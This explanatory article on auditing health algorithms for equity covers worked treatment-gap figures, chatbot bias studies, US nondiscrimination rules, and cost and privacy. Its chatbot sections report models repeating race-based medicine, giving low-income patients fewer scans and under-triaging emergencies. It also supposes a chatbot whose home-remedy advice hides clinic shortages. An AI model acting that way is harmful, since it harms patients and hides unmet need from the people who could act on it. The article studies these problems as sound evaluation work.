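If the clinic's records contain 100 ill people from group B, a street health campaign finds 60, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 60 / 30, or 200. The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If people who avoid clinics also avoid street campaigns, the true number is higher.

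### Counting losses at each stage

In the fourth step, evaluators track people from illness to treatment. In the example, the algorithm flags 80% of the diagnosed people in each group and nobody else. Suppose 75% of those flagged in group A get treatment, but only 50% in group B, and nobody gets treatment without a flag.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 200 |
| Have a diagnosis | 180 (90%) | 100 (50%) |
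| Algorithm flags them | 144 (80% of the diagnosed) | 80 (80% of the diagnosed) |
| Reach treatment | 108 (75% of the flagged) | 40 (50% of the flagged) |
| Share of ill people who get treatment | 54% | 20% |

The last row is the product of the percentages above it: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 for group A and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 for group B. The algorithm is the only stage where the two groups do equally well, so an evaluator who checked only that stage would find nothing wrong.

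Dividing a stage into smaller ones can narrow down the cause. In the earlier diabetes example, 75 of the 100 undiagnosed people in group B never saw a doctor, and 25 saw one but got no diagnosis.

To count how many ill people in each group were treated, evaluators need linked records of test results, flags, appointments and prescriptions. The count can be too high if a hospital records a booking as treatment. For example, if staff booked an appointment for everyone the algorithm flagged, the hospital could report that 72% of ill people in group A and 40% in group B were "in treatment", although many of them never attended.

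### Comparing the fix with a change in access

The same figures show how much each change could achieve for group B.

| Change for group B | Share of ill people who get treatment |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| The algorithm flags every diagnosed person | 25% |
| Flagged people reach treatment as often as in group A | 30% |
| Doctors diagnose as large a share as in group A | 36% |
| Equal diagnosis and equal attendance | 54% |

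Even an algorithm that caught every recorded case would close only 5 points of the 34-point gap. It would still be worth having, because ten more people would get treatment. If attendance in group B matched group A's, the same improvement would help 15 people, so better access also makes the fix more useful.

Equal attendance alone closes 10 points of the gap and equal diagnosis alone closes 16, but together they close all 34. The other 8 points come from people who need both changes. The share of the gap attributed to attendance therefore depends on the order of the calculation, since equal attendance closes 10 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after equal diagnosis. An evaluator can report both figures or their average, 14.

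The table is also based on the assumption that newly diagnosed people would reach treatment as often as people doctors had already diagnosed. They might do so less often, especially if they live further away. If only 30% of them reached treatment, equal diagnosis would raise group B's rate to about 30% instead of 36%.

A hospital can pay for rides to appointments, but that may not equalize attendance. In one of the trials that Shekelle and colleagues reviewed, rides made no difference to missed appointments. The calculation shows how much the hospital would gain if the rides worked perfectly, and a trial can test whether they work. The clinic could offer rides to 40 of the 80 flagged people in group B, chosen at random. This trial would probably detect a rise in attendance from 50% to 75%, but it would usually miss a rise to 60%.

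### Following patients after the fix

Once the fix is in use, the evaluator repeats the count of people treated in each group, and ideally does the same at a similar hospital that hasn't changed its algorithm. Small numbers make a real change hard to detect. If 200 people in group B are ill each year, a rise in treatment from 20% to 25% means ten more people treated, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 13. Four years of data from before the fix and four from after, with different patients each year, would narrow the interval to a rise of between 1 and 9 points.

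Chakradeo and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which biased decisions made with an algorithm add to the inequalities that shape later data. Undiagnosed people in group B would also be missing from the data for the algorithm's next version. Repeating the random blood tests every few years would show whether this was happening.

The data needed for follow-up may also disappear, as it did when Medicare dropped its equity measures for dialysis clinics. A hospital should therefore keep its own copy of the figures from before the fix.

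### Reporting what remains

The final report should give the algorithm's results and the treatment rates on the same page. Its main statement could read: "The algorithm flags 80% of diagnosed patients in both groups, but 54% of ill people in group A and 20% in group B get treatment." It should then list the people who still go without treatment and the organizations that could help them get it.

| Ill people in group B without treatment | Number | Who could act |
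|---|---|---|
| Never saw a doctor | 75 | The city, insurers and the hospital board |
| Saw a doctor but got no diagnosis | 25 | The clinic's medical director |
| Had a diagnosis but no flag | 20 | The developer and the hospital |
| Had a flag but didn't reach treatment | 40 | The clinic, insurers and the bus company |

Being on this list doesn't imply blame, as in Young's account of shared responsibility. But if a report assigns responsibility to "the health system", nobody has a specific task. For each row, the evaluator should ask for a named person, a next action and a date, and record any refusal.

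Ordinary fairness reporting doesn't guarantee any of this. Chakradeo and colleagues describe fairness as a mandatory part of reporting on new clinical prediction models, citing the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. A developer could meet such a general requirement by reporting the two 80% figures.

### Testing medical chatbots

Patients and doctors also ask chatbots medical questions, and chatbots answer in text instead of giving a score. To test one for bias, an evaluator writes a medical case, changes only the patient's race or income, and compares the answers. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluator has to ask it repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot recommends a CT scan in 60 of 100 answers when the patient is rich and 45 of 100 when the patient is poor. The 95% confidence interval for that 15-point difference runs from about 1 to 29 points. With only ten answers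 for each patient, chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

Early tests checked whether chatbots repeated false beliefs about race. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, on subjects such as kidney function and lung capacity. All four sometimes repeated race-based medicine, including the claim that Black people's muscle mass justifies a different kidney formula.

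*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to draw out biased answers. Doctors, health equity specialists and members of the public rated answers from Google's medical models. Some questions came in pairs that differed only in details such as the patient's identity. For these, raters considered whether the ideal answers should differ, because different advice is sometimes correct.

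Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had one version with no social details and 31 that described the patient's race, income, housing or other characteristics. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and basic tests or no tests more often for those described as having a low income. They also recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

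In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and varied details including the patient's race, gender and barriers to care, collecting 960 answers from ChatGPT Health. None of those three details had a significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients. The chatbot also recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52% of the emergencies. A chatbot can therefore treat groups alike and still be dangerous, probably most of all for people who have no doctor to correct it.

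Companies replace their models often, so none of these results should stand in for a test of the version that patients are using now.

### When identical advice is unfair

Two people with diabetes ask a chatbot about similar foot infections, and it tells both to see a doctor within 24 hours. One calls her doctor and goes that afternoon. The other has no doctor or insurance and works until after the clinic closes. The chatbot passes a test that compares its answers because they are identical, but the second patient can't follow the advice in time. If 200 people in each of two groups got this advice, and 75% of the first group and 50% of the second could act on it, 150 people in the first group and 100 in the second would see a doctor.

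Better advice for the second patient might name a free clinic with evening hours and explain which symptoms mean she should go to an emergency department whatever the cost. By contrast, Omar and colleagues found that poorer patients got fewer scans for the same symptoms. Advice can reasonably vary in how a patient should get care, but a low income is not a medical reason to recommend less care.

An evaluator can give the chatbot two separate scores. For the first, doctors judge whether it recommends the same care whenever the medical facts are the same. For the second, someone calls the suggested clinic to ask about its hours, prices and next free appointment, then judges whether the patient could get that care. A week later, the evaluator could also ask users who agreed to be contacted whether they saw a doctor. The results would leave out people who don't reply or can't get online at all.

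A chatbot that adapts its advice to shortages could also hide them. If it steers people who live far from a clinic towards home remedies, fewer of them will ask for appointments, and the clinic's records will show less unmet demand. The company running the chatbot could counter this by publishing, for each area, how often users said they couldn't get the care the chatbot recommended.

### Current guidance for evaluators

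Runquist's November 2026 article in JMIR AI is written for the leaders who decide which AI tools a US health system buys. Runquist tells them to set up governance before deploying a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article includes a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as an input.

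The article's most useful feature may be that Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific leadership roles, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that a problem belongs to someone else. But the article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the checklist finds inequities. Runquist also acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients. Hospital leaders have far more control over what they buy and monitor than over bus routes or insurance, so advice to them can do only a limited amount to change the causes of unequal access.

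In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) calls for involving patients and communities early. It accompanied a September paper that followed a national roundtable in July. Bone (2026), in *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*, reports that the Observatory wants anti-racism requirements to be compulsory. In KFF's podcast episode *AI in Health Care* (2026), Uché Blackstock, a US emergency physician, similarly argues that communities should help shape the governance of AI, not just regulators and review boards.

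Early involvement should help with the first step of an evaluation, naming the suspected causes. But a hospital that recruits its advisers in the waiting room will hear only from people who came in for care. To learn about the 75 people in group B who never saw a doctor, it would have to recruit through employers, churches, food banks or housing offices.

### The US rule on decision tools

US law gives hospitals some duty to look for these problems. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision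 support tools* and CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, reproduce the text.

The regulation's section on decision tools was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the regulation concerning gender identity in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions still applied.

The duty to identify tools is broad but has gaps. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. A score based only on postcode, employment and missed visits might fall outside that duty, even if it disadvantaged Black patients. The hospital would still be forbidden to discriminate through the score, but it would have less reason to look for the problem.

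What counts as reasonable is also vague. According to the National Law Review, one consideration is whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking developers for information or analysing complaints. The government did not prescribe specific ways to reduce the risk. In April 2025, shortly before hospitals had to comply, the American College of Radiology reported that policy changes and a reorganization had made the government's enforcement plans less clear.

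Separately, in July 2026, the US health department (HHS) ended "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which had covered practices that disadvantaged a racial group without any intent to do so. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, explains that a 2001 Supreme Court decision already prevented individuals from suing over such effects under Title VI. Now that the government has ended its own rule, they effectively have no remedy under that law.

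This change may also affect the regulation on decision tools. The Section 1557 regulation, as published in the eCFR (the government's online collection of federal regulations), requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which no longer cover unintended effects. Structural inequity often disadvantages Black patients unintentionally, and it is therefore less clear whether a hospital breaks the law by using an algorithm that does the same. The separate duties to identify tools and reduce risk remain. HHS also says it will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination, so an evaluator's figures could still matter in a legal case.

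HHS also removed a provision that had allowed organizations to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. The removal doesn't automatically forbid a fairness fix that uses race, but a hospital planning one would be wise to get legal advice. Offering help based on travel time or lack of insurance carries less legal risk and addresses the cause of the inequity more directly.

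Hospitals are also losing a source of information about the tools they buy. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, including the intended population, the training data, the known risks and how the developer had tested it. In October 2026 the federal office for health information technology, ONC, dropped this requirement as part of a wider deregulation. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it still dropped the requirement to provide facts about AI tools. The changes take effect between late December 2026 and January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*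 (2026).

A hospital will therefore still have a duty to look for discrimination but lose an easy way to learn what its software does. It can demand the same facts in its contracts, and Runquist provides sample clauses. A large hospital chain is more likely than a rural clinic to get a vendor to accept them.

### Missing data, cost, privacy and power

Evaluators who don't have the data for the seven steps can often report a range instead. With the 200 blood tests in each group, an evaluator would know only that each group has between 150 and 250 ill people. Since 108 people in group A and 40 in group B get treatment, the treatment rate is between 43% and 72% in group A and between 16% and 27% in group B. These ranges are wide but don't overlap. If the hospital has no data on race, the evaluator can compare neighbourhoods, as long as the report doesn't present the result as a comparison of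 racial groups.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for small clinics. If each test cost $100, including the work of finding people, 400 tests would cost $40,000. The tests would also help some patients directly, by finding about 24 ill people without a diagnosis, 20 of them in group B. Neighbouring clinics could share a survey. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A clinic that can't afford any survey can still use its own appointment records to count how many flagged patients reach treatment.

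Linking health records to addresses and insurance puts patients' privacy at risk, and people who fear the authorities may avoid a clinic that asks too many questions. An analyst can convert each address into a band of travel times and then delete the address. Publishing results only for large areas protects the privacy of three patients in a village, but it can hide that none of them got treatment. The hospital can share the results for small areas confidentially with people who can act on them.

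Evaluators have some control over what a hospital says about its algorithm, but they can't open a clinic or extend anyone's insurance, and the board may ignore even an excellent report. Evaluators can refuse to call the algorithm fair based on equal sensitivity alone, and they can send the city the number of people who never reached a doctor. An evaluator employed by the hospital may be pressured to leave out embarrassing figures. That pressure is easier to resist if both sides agree before the work starts that the hospital will publish the share of ill people treated in each group, whatever the result.
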